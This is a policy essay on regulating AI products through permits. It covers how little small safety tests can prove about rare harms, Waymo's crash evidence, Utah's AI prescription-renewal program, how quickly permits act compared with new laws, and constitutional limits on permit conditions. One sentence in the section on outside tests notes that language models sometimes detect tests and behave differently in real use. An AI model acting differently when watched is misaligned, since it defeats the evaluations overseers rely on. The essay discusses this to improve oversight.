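Some conditions are easy to check. An agency can measure a data center's noise with a sound meter, or look in a log to see whether a doctor reviewed a prescription. It is much harder to check whether a driverless car poses an "unreasonable risk", or whether software renews prescriptions safely. The worst harms are rare, so even a dangerous system may cause none during a short test. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that wants the permit.

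### What 250 patients can prove

Suppose Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 250 patients and none comes to serious harm. The state could then say, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk of serious harm is no higher than about 1.2 percent per patient. If the risk were 1.2 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 250 patients avoided serious harm by luck, and at a higher risk that chance would be smaller.

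The same reasoning works for any number of patients. If R is the chance that one patient avoids serious harm, the chance that n patients all avoid it is Rⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a maximum risk per patient of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This approximation is inaccurate for very small groups, so the first row below uses the exact formula.

| Patients without a serious harm | Highest risk the result leaves open | Serious harms per 10,000 patients at that risk |
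|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two stages) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. To decide whether a limit is acceptable, an agency also needs to know how often patients are seriously harmed in ordinary care. One serious harm among the first 250 patients would raise the limit to about 1.9 percent, so it makes sense to decide beforehand how many harms should stop the program.

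A small first stage is still good at finding common mistakes. If the software made a certain error in one case out of 50, a sample of 250 cases would have a 99 percent chance of including it at least once.

The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, that the software stays the same, and that someone would notice a harm. All three assumptions are doubtful for Doctronic's program. Few patients take any one drug on its long list, and ten trouble-free patients on a blood thinner are very weak evidence about its risk. Some harms, such as slow kidney damage, may not appear for months. As long as doctors can block a bad renewal, a clean record is evidence about the software and the doctors together. To judge the software alone, the state has to count the harmful renewals the software would have issued if nobody had stopped it.

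Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients, far more than Doctronic's first two stages include. After those stages, doctors would review as little as 5 percent of renewals, and at that rate the software would make 600,000 renewals before doctors had reviewed 30,000.

### Why 50,000 miles say almost nothing about deaths

The classic calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

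California requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for an ordinary car. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 5,500 times the human average. A driver a hundred times as deadly as average would have about a 95 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Even the 500,000 miles required for a heavy truck would not rule out a death rate 550 times the human average.

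The test miles are more useful for detecting frequent problems. A car that froze in traffic once every 5,000 miles would probably freeze about ten times in 50,000 miles. The mileage rule can keep a plainly unreliable system from advancing, but it cannot show that a reliable one is safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for stricter tests that allow for some crashes.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
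|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances grow quickly because, as the second row shows, estimating a rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 events, and human drivers cover 8.8 billion miles for every 96 deaths. The last row assumes that the fleet is 20 percent safer and that the regulator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

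*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and two companies had relied on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are very few crashes. It proposed a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. But Kalra and Paddock didn't use that approximation to calculate the 275 million miles, so the objection doesn't make a 50,000-mile test any more informative about deaths.

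### What 271 million miles can show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. RAND's figure of 275 million miles would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths and was compared with the national average.

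Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, since it has driven relatively little on freeways, so its figures don't cover the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026. Even on surface streets, it can take a long time to gather enough driving in a single city to draw a conclusion. In Atlanta, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the first 5.4 million miles that Waymo drove there. Waymo had none, but a typical driver would also have had about a 30 percent chance of having none, by luck. That distance is more than a hundred times what California requires at each phase.

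Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024. Companies have had to report very minor bumps that human drivers rarely mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and the crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers.

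The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though that figure is based on a small number of crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer people were hurt.

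Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's reading of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it wasn't fully independent. But three methods with different weaknesses have produced results in the same direction, which makes a strong case that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets studied.

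Nobody can extend that finding to other companies, because no federal rule requires them to report how far their cars drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the types of crashes each company reports. This can show, for instance, whether rear-end collisions make up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not how often its cars crash. California's quarterly mileage reports should let the DMV calculate crash rates for every company with a deployment permit.

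Waymo drove most of its miles after it had begun carrying the public. An agency that required this much evidence beforehand would never have received it, because no company could afford to drive that far without customers. An agency therefore has to grant permission while the risk of rare harms is still uncertain, and keep the power to restrict the service as evidence arrives. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended that regulators run pilots, review the results on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly.

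### Reports that companies write about themselves

The disengagement count was the main public measure of driverless cars in California for about a decade, but the DMV has now dropped it. A driver's takeover counted only if safety required it. The last full year of reports that the California DMV (2026) announced ended in November 2025 and covered more than 9 million test miles.

Companies decided for themselves which disengagements they had to report. Critics said this gave companies room to withhold incidents, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Companies also objected to the reports. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a car was ready for commercial use. It also describes companies'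 argument that the numbers ignored differences in how each company tests.

The companies had a point, because how often drivers take over depends partly on where the cars are tested. If one company's drivers take over once every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another's take over once every 1,000 miles in a crowded downtown, the second company may well have the better system. A company could also improve its score by choosing easy streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

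Still, as Claims Journal (2020) noted, disengagements were the only standardized measure available. They were more useful for identifying what went wrong than for ranking companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California's reports to classify the causes of disengagements. California's new system failure reports keep some of this information, but companies still decide which events count as failures.

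Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal crash records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Nearly all the descriptions contained redactions, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. Phrases such as "sustained minor damage" could mean many things. The researchers recommend standard codes for damage, one main record for each crash, and monthly mileage broken down by location and by whether a person was supervising the car. California uses the federal format, so the reports its DMV receives will have the weaknesses that remain unless the DMV asks companies for more information.

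An agency can rely less on what a company chooses to report by comparing the company's reports with police records, insurance claims and complaints, and by requesting the original recordings for a random selection of trips. These checks also make it harder for a company to mislead the agency, as Cruise did when it withheld details of its 2023 crash.

### Reviewers, safety cases and outside tests

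When doctors paid by the company review an AI's decisions, as in Utah, their agreement with the software is informative only to the extent that they review carefully. If the software makes 20 unsafe recommendations out of 1,000 and doctors who have come to trust it catch half of them, the agency would see 99 percent agreement and never learn about the other ten.

One remedy is to have doctors decide some cases before they see the software's answer. An agency could also slip in invented cases with a known danger, such as two drugs that should never be taken together, and count how often the software and the reviewers miss it. Ideally the state would choose and pay some of the reviewers. The American College of Physicians also wants reports of near misses, which would give an agency many more events to learn from than serious harms alone.

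A safety case can include evidence about dangers that are too rare to appear in a test drive. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But those crashes began with human mistakes, so a similar simulation could miss mistakes that people rarely make, such as freezing when a power cut turns off the traffic signals.

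The company also chooses which hazards and tests to include in its safety case. An agency therefore needs someone who can ask what is missing, and it should be able to run its own tests. If a car correctly handled 300 varied freeway closures on a test track, the rule of three would put its failure rate for similar closures below about 1 percent. This can be much more efficient than ordinary driving, since the car might have to travel a very long way on public roads to meet 300 closures. The track would have to resemble real roadworks, with badly placed cones and moving workers, and the company shouldn't know every layout in advance.

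Recent language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. An agency should therefore also examine real cases chosen at random.

### When the software changes after approval

An update can improve an AI system overall and still introduce a new fault. If Doctronic replaced its model four times at regular intervals during the first 1,250 patients, each of the five versions would have handled only about 250. Even a perfect record would rule out only risks above 1.2 percent for the current version. The state could rely on the results from all 1,250 patients only if it had good reason to think the versions behaved alike.

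Waymo faces the same problem on a larger scale. Most of its safety figures combine all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few miles per version for reliable comparisons. Recent miles count for more only because there are more of them. Waymo says it evaluates each new version against its own criteria before release, but an outsider can't confirm from the combined figures that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones.

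Requiring a full new approval for every update would be a mistake, since it would delay urgent repairs and encourage companies to keep old software. A permit condition could instead match the checks to the size of the change:

- For a minor fix, the company would tell the agency what changed and record the software version in all its later reports.
- For a new or retrained model, it would also repeat a set of standard tests, along with new cases it had not seen before, and then release the model to a small part of its fleet or a few patients.
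- For a new task, such as starting prescriptions instead of renewing them, it would go back to an earlier stage of the permit.

The company could make an emergency repair immediately and send the test results afterward. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

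A company that uses someone else's model may not know when the model changes, so the permit could require a fixed version or a contract that obliges the supplier to report changes.

### Do agencies have the staff for this?

Little public information exists on how many engineers and statisticians permitting agencies employ. California's DMV and Utah's AI office can both call on outside experts. State insurance regulators share one AI questionnaire, which takes less work than having each state write its own.

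In the IIHS study, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each incident, and they settled the remaining cases together. Teoh and colleagues called this method unsustainable as fleets grow. If companies had to submit clean data in a standard form, an agency could do much of the same analysis with one good statistician. It could write that requirement into its permits and charge applicants a fee to cover the cost.

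Judging a safety case or designing tests for a language model takes rarer skills, and the people who have them often work for the industry. An agency can hire these experts for a particular review if they disclose their clients and have no stake in the applicant or its rivals. It still needs at least one technical employee who can tell good advice from bad, or it will depend on a consultant instead of the company.

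### What studies of regulatory sandboxes have measured

Utah's program is a kind of regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies try a product under relaxed rules and closer supervision. Financial regulators have the longest experience with these programs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. A year later, it reported that about 90 percent of the firms in its first group that had completed tests were moving toward a wider launch.

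*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that after firms entered the program, they raised about 15 percent more capital than similar firms outside it, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The paper attributed this partly to investors having better information about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

These are real benefits, especially for small companies with useful products. But a firm can attract investors and launch successfully while its customers lose money. To learn about safety, researchers would have to compare losses and complaints among customers of similar firms inside and outside the sandbox. This is difficult because regulators admit the firms they consider promising, which might have treated their customers well anyway. Many tests are also too small to reveal rare harms.

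Utah could collect better evidence. If more patients wanted AI renewals than doctors had time to review, the state could decide by lottery who got them first, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits between those patients and the ones who waited. With a few hundred patients, the state could detect only large differences, but it would be measuring patients' health directly, including any harm from waiting.

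## Are permit conditions faster than new laws?

In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after three of them entered a construction closure. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, and 30 months later companies still didn't have to follow it. Comparing only these two periods exaggerates how much faster permits are, because California had already spent years getting into a position to act within a week.

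An agency can restrict a company within days or weeks by changing the conditions for that company, but only after a legislature has given the agency the authority and the agency has written its conditions. Writing them usually takes a year or more, and an agency that lacks the authority has to wait for a new law.

### How long each step took

| Step | Example | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
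| Getting authority | California's driverless-car law | Introduced February 2012 | Signed September 2012 | 7 months |
| Getting authority | Utah's AI office | Session opened January 2024 | Law took effect May 2024 | 3½ months |
| Writing conditions | California's rules for testing with a safety driver | Law signed September 2012 | In effect September 2014 | 2 years |
| Writing conditions | California's first rules for driverless service | Law signed September 2012 | In effect April 2018 | 5½ years |
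| Writing conditions | California's revised rules | Draft August 2024 | Adopted April 2026 | 20 months |
| Writing conditions | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Law took effect May 2024 | Signed October 2025 | 17 months |
| Writing conditions | Pennsylvania's model tariff for data centers | Hearing April 2025 | Order May 2026 | Just over a year |
| Writing conditions | Insurance regulators' AI questionnaire | Bulletin December 2023 | Pilot began March 2026 | 27 months |
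| Changing one company's terms | Cruise's suspension | Crash October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | 22 days |
| Changing one company's terms | Utah's proposed changes for Doctronic | Medical board's letter April 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 | 16 days |
| Changing one company's terms | Waymo's freeway ban | Incident November 5, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 6 days |
| Passing a law with its own duties | Utah's mental health chatbot law | Session opened January 2025 | In effect May 2025 | 3½ months |
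| Passing a law with its own duties | Colorado's AI law | Signed May 2024 | Replacement due to start January 2027 | 31 months |
| Passing a law with its own duties | The European Union's rules for high-risk AI | Proposed April 2021 | First duties due December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |

The California and Utah legislatures acted faster than the agencies that carried out their laws. But Utah's 17 months include time before Doctronic applied, and the office had signed its first agreement, for a school mental health app, in 2024, according to The National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026). The comparison also favors legislatures because it leaves out bills that never passed. New York's governor withdrew a plan to legalize driverless services, and a similar bill stalled in Washington, D.C. As of early December 2026, none of the three major proposals in Congress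 to regulate the most capable AI had become law. Most measures in one of them would take 18 months to start, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Permits save the most time when an agency already has the authority it needs. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission based its model tariff on three sections of the state's 1978 utility code, which cover its general powers and require fair rates, so it could start work on data centers without new legislation. Existing authority may not cover every new condition, though. When the commission considered making data centers bring their own power generation, the energy company Exus argued that this might require legislation, and the commission left the idea out.

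### Why conditions take so long to write

California's 2012 autonomous vehicle law required the DMV to adopt rules by January 1, 2015. The DMV finished the rules for testing with a safety driver on time, but the rules for driverless service came more than three years late. When the DMV announced revised rules in April 2026, some provisions took effect immediately, but companies had months to prepare for others.

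In Pennsylvania, public comment periods took up only 75 of the 371 days between the commission's hearing on April 24, 2025, and its adoption of the model tariff. The commission took about five months to turn the first round of comments into a draft and more than four months to turn the second into a final order, so hiring more staff would probably have saved more time than hearing from fewer people.

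Laws that impose duties directly often need detailed rules too. In November 2020, California voters approved a privacy measure that required a state agency to regulate automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the provision "essentially a placeholder" until the agency wrote rules for it. Those rules apply from January 2027, more than six years after the vote.

Colorado's legislature had trouble even settling on a law. The 2024 act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to move the date to June, according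 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In May 2026, they replaced the act with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the original will never take effect.

The replacement law also needs rules. Colorado's attorney general published revised draft rules on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The Chamber wanted businesses to have at least 12 months after the final rules were published, which would have delayed the start until about the end of 2027.

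The European Union has also postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first requirements would have applied.

Delay hurts different people under the two approaches because permitting keeps a product out of use until it is approved, while legislators can debate a new law with the product already in use. Companies couldn't offer driverless rides in California until the state's 2018 rules took effect, so people had to wait for any benefits, but the cars put nobody at risk. In Colorado, employers could keep using AI to screen job applicants without the new protections while legislators argued.

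The difference in speed between permit conditions and new laws depends on whether the agency enforces the permit requirement. In Memphis, the health department decided that xAI's temporary turbines didn't need a permit, so the company ran them for about a year without permit conditions.

### Changing one company's terms

Permits are faster once the conditions exist. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after its car dragged a pedestrian, and it restricted Waymo in six days. The six-day figure slightly understates the delay, since Waymo's cars had also driven into freeway construction zones in May. A lawsuit can take far longer. Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI on May 1, 2026, and reportedly no court had ruled by the time the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

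An agency can also change permit conditions to fix its own mistakes. Doctronic's agreement originally let the company ask for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions across its whole list of drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The office also removed flecainide and butalbital (a sedative found in some headache pills) from the list. None of these changes needed a vote in the legislature.

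The state gets this much flexibility only with specific permits. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency may have to invite public comment or hold a hearing before it revokes a general permit. If Utah moved to standard terms for low-risk medical software, it could approve companies faster but might find it harder to correct a bad term for all of them at once.

### Loosening can be just as quick

An agency with the power to tighten a condition within days can usually relax it just as quickly. The director of Utah's AI office could have used the same power to lower Doctronic's count of 250 instead of raising it, and the agreement doesn't require the office to ask the public first.

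The state has already relaxed one requirement this way. About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that it and Doctronic had adjusted the company's data collection "by mutual agreement". The company would report the main safety figures first and economic and public health results later. This was reasonable for a small program, but the public learned of it only afterward.

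The public also had little chance to influence the original terms. State law doesn't require public comment on these agreements, and the office publishes the signed agreement but treats the company's application as a protected record. The program "quietly launched", according to the Associated Press, and even the state medical board learned of it late. Biber and Ruhl expect more public participation in specific permits than in the use of general ones, but a legislature has to require it.

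A company and an agency can relax a permit condition in a private meeting. Legislatures can weaken protections too, as Colorado's did before anyone had to follow its AI act, but they have to pass a bill, so opponents can read the text, lobby against it and find out how each legislator voted.

An agency could avoid this drawback and keep most of its speed by giving notice only before it loosens a condition. It often has to tighten conditions quickly because someone may get hurt, but loosening them is rarely as urgent, so it could publish the proposed change and its evidence two weeks beforehand. For Waymo, that might mean two more weeks without freeway rides, which would be a real loss to passengers, but highway workers and the police would have a chance to point out a danger missing from the company's data.

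### When a law is worth the wait

Some decisions are important enough that elected legislators should make them. In its reply to the medical board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing defended Doctronic's program partly by citing the 2024 law, which lets the state test AI in any industry. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had written that it supported the "legislative mandate to explore AI implementation". Neither side disputed the office's authority, but such a broad law is weak evidence that legislators wanted software to renew prescriptions.

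Soon after the state announced the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) let the office extend an agreement twice instead of once, for 12 months each time. Doctronic could therefore operate until October 2028, a year later than the 2024 law would have allowed. Legislators who objected to AI prescribing could have used the bill to forbid it, but the bill did not, so the legislature's support for the program is clearer than it was in 2025.

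A law can also cover every company at once. Doctronic's agreement binds only Doctronic, while Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots applies to anyone who offers one in the state. Permit conditions can vary even within a single program. Pennsylvania's model tariff lets each utility decide whether to apply it to customers below the usual size threshold. The state's consumer advocate warned that without clear criteria, this discretion would create a "patchwork", with some utilities offering easier terms to attract data centers.

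Businesses want rules they can rely on. Colorado's attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. Crenshaw replied that such a promise wouldn't bind anyone later and gave companies "nothing concrete to plan against". A company with a Utah agreement has even less certainty, because the office can end it at will. That may not deter a start-up testing one product, but a hospital would hesitate to rebuild its pharmacy around such an agreement.

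Legislatures also control funding, and they don't always provide it. Utah's 2026 amendments included no funding and removed a clause that expressly let the office set application fees. Yet the office must regularly audit every company in the program, and in October 2026 it added three health programs that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). If the office can't afford to check what companies report, its power to act quickly won't help much.

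### What an agency can learn first

Legislators writing a general law have to guess how a new product will behave. With a permit, an agency can let a few people use the product, see what goes wrong and then change the terms. It can also tailor the terms to each product, which Biber and Ruhl see as an advantage of specific permits. A blood thinner and an acne cream need different safeguards, and a legislature can hardly vote on each drug.

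Utah's officials similarly argue that most of the state's rules predate the technology and may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm the rules were meant to prevent. A temporary agreement lets the state test whether a rule needs to change. If it doesn't, the state can let the agreement expire.

The office seems to have learned from Doctronic. It says software in its clinical programs must now ordinarily reach a numerical rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, which Doctronic's original agreement didn't require. Companies also may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, as Doctronic's terms of service once did, and they need malpractice insurance that covers AI or enough money to insure themselves. The state made these improvements within about a year of signing with Doctronic.

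Lessons from an agreement with one company can also lead to a law that covers the whole industry. Utah signed its agreement for a school mental health app in 2024, and the next year the state's AI office supported a law on mental health chatbots. The law limits what companies can do with users' personal information and requires them to disclose that the user is talking to a machine. The timing shows that a legislature can move quickly on a narrow product that state officials have already studied, though it doesn't prove that the agreement shaped the law.

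### Laws that leave the details to an agency

Utah already combines the two approaches. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, requires every agreement to specify safeguards, limits on the product's use, disclosures to consumers and reports to the office, and it limits the first term to 12 months. By November 30 each year, the office must tell a legislative committee what it has learned and which laws it recommends. Within these requirements, the office can choose the drugs, the number of patients and how closely doctors supervise the software.

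The National Law Review suggests that programs like those in Utah and Texas could serve as models for testing high-risk AI. A state that copied Utah's program could improve it by putting more of the protections in the law. For example, the legislature could require a doctor to approve every prescription renewal until the state publishes evidence that the software is safe enough without that approval. The agency would decide how much evidence each group of drugs needed. If the agency never decided, doctors would still have to approve every renewal.

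Such a rule could also let an agency block a good product by doing nothing. The law could give the agency 90 days to decide once a company submits its results, and require it to publish its reasons for any refusal. California's experience suggests a deadline alone isn't enough, so the legislature should also pay for the staff needed to meet it.

The law should also make every permission expire, so that a temporary test doesn't become permanent because nobody reviews it. Federal general permits for water pollution last five years, and an agency can let one lapse without the procedures that revoking it might require. Companies that want to keep operating then have a reason to show that the permit still makes sense.

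## What legal limits do permit conditions meet?

A legislature can let an agency set the details of a permit, but the law still limits what the agency can require. A company can ask a court to strike down a condition, and a higher level of government may override it. Few judges have ruled on conditions aimed at AI, so most of the leading cases come from older disputes over other subjects, such as beach houses and tooth whitening.

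### Staying within the statute

An agency can pursue only the purposes its statute gives it. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the NAACP wanted the commission to forbid job discrimination at the utilities it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the "public interest" meant serving the public's interest in plentiful energy at fair prices. The commission could stop utilities from charging customers for the costs of illegal discrimination, but it could not set employment policy.

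Each state's courts interpret its own utility laws, but a commission that tried to regulate AI models would probably meet the same objection. Training a large model can make a data center's power use rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds, which can disturb the grid. A commission could require the owner to smooth out those swings, but it could hardly require proof that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, because that risk has nothing to do with the price or reliability of electricity.

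A mandate to protect health has limits too. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's cap on the size of sugary drinks, ruling that the Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to the city council. The city's transportation department would face a similar argument if it refused a robotaxi permit in order to protect drivers' jobs. Utah's AI office is less vulnerable to that argument because the legislature gave it power to make agreements with companies in any industry.

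### Conditions on land

Conditions on building permits must pass an extra test, because a local government might use them to get land or money without paying. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a planning commission that lets the owner of a vacant lot build only if she allows it to hold its annual holiday party in her backyard. She will probably agree if she wants the permit badly enough. The Court called this sort of demand extortion because the party is unrelated to any legitimate interest in how she uses the land.

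The test has two parts. In *Nollan* (1987), the California Coastal Commission let a family build a bigger beach house only if the public could walk across their stretch of beach. The commission worried that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path behind the house would not improve that view. The Court required an "essential nexus", or close connection, between the condition and the government's reason for controlling the land. In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city told the owner of a plumbing supply store that she could expand it if she gave up land, some of it for a bicycle path. The path was connected to the extra traffic from a larger store, but the city hadn't shown how much of that traffic the path would offset. The Court added that a condition must be in "rough proportionality" to the project's impact.

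*Koontz* (2013) extended both parts of the test to demands for money, and to permits that an agency refuses because the applicant won't pay. George Sheetz, who wanted to put a small prefabricated house on his land, had to pay his county a traffic fee of $23,420. The county set the fee from a schedule, without estimating how much traffic his house would cause. California's courts thought the test didn't apply because the county's elected board had set the schedule. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the test applies to legislatures as well as agencies. The Court left open whether a fee for a whole class of buildings must be tailored to each building as closely as a fee negotiated with a single owner. That question matters to any county that wants to charge data centers a standard fee.

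Suppose a county approves a data center on the condition that it runs only AI models that have passed a safety test. The table compares that condition with others the county might set.

| Condition | Does the two-part test apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep noise below a set level at the property line | No | Valid, if the zoning law covers noise |
| Pay $800,000 toward a $2 million fire engine, having caused 40% of the need for it | Yes | Valid |
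| Pay the full $2 million on the same facts | Yes | Invalid, because it is out of proportion |
| Pay $5 million to an AI safety laboratory | Yes | Invalid, because it has no connection with the building's local effects |
| Run only safety-tested models | Probably not | Probably beyond the county's zoning power |

The last condition limits how owners use their land but doesn't require them to give up land or money, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sheetz* that different rules govern such limits. A court would ask whether the limit was reasonably necessary for a substantial public purpose, and whether it destroyed too much of the property's value or upset plans the owner had relied on when investing. An owner who could easily fill the building with tested models would lose little. If nobody offered a suitable test, the building might stand idle, and the owner's claim would be much stronger.

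The county would have more trouble with its own zoning law, which generally gives it power over land use and the effects on the surrounding area. A model that helps someone write malicious software is no more dangerous to people nearby than to people far away. The lack of a specifically local effect would also defeat the condition if a court did apply the two-part test.

Outside land use, agencies have more room to ask for something valuable in exchange for a permit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the government disclose trade secrets from its applications. The Supreme Court held that a company that knows the terms when it applies generally can't object to them later, but may be owed compensation if the law promised secrecy when it submitted the data. California's DMV can therefore require a safety case to include confidential details about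 a driving system, though it should be careful about what secrecy it promises.

### A fair hearing

An agency that suspends a permit usually has to tell the holder why and offer a hearing. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the timing depends on how much the holder stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without more procedure, and how much the public would lose by waiting.

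In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing. But the state had not assured him a prompt hearing afterward, so he could have served the whole suspension before being heard.

California's freeway order against Waymo looks sound under these cases. The company could go on carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and it has not denied that its cars entered the closure on US 101. Waiting would have left road crews in danger. A hearing within 21 days is probably prompt enough for a dispute about complicated software. The process for lifting a restriction is weaker, because the DMV has no deadline for deciding whether new evidence is good enough. A company that submitted convincing data and heard nothing for months would have a reasonable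 complaint.

The DMV also runs the hearing on its own accusation. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a case about a Wisconsin medical board, the Supreme Court held that an agency can both investigate and judge unless there is some further sign of bias.

Doctronic has much less protection. The Constitution requires a hearing only when the government would take away something a person is entitled to keep, and in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) the Court held that a professor on a one-year contract was not entitled to another year. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at will, so the company would struggle to show that it was entitled to keep the agreement.

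### When the licensed activity is talking

A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than a car's turns do, so conditions on what it tells people are easier to challenge in court. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required pregnancy centers to post notices, some of them about state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. States may still regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech, and they may require professionals to disclose plain facts about their services.

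These exceptions cover much of what Utah requires of Doctronic. Sending a renewal to a pharmacy is an act with physical consequences, and a notice that the patient is dealing with AI states a simple fact. A ban on false claims to hold a medical license is also fairly safe, since misleading commercial claims get little protection. A state would find it much harder to defend a condition forbidding a health chatbot from mentioning unproven treatments. That condition would restrict information because of its subject, and courts usually allow such restrictions only if the state has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

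The government may not withhold a benefit because someone exercises a constitutional right, a principle the Supreme Court repeated in *Sheetz*. A permit condition can therefore be unconstitutional even if the company wanted the permit. Reporting requirements can raise the same issue. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring crash reports is very different from that, but requiring a report on how a chatbot answers political questions would be similar.

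Judges haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. xAI is now raising the question in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of realistic intimate images of people from ordinary photographs. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that it restricts speech based on content, and the Justice Department filed in the company's support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused on September 4, 2026, to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, and the company has appealed.

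### Boards run by competitors

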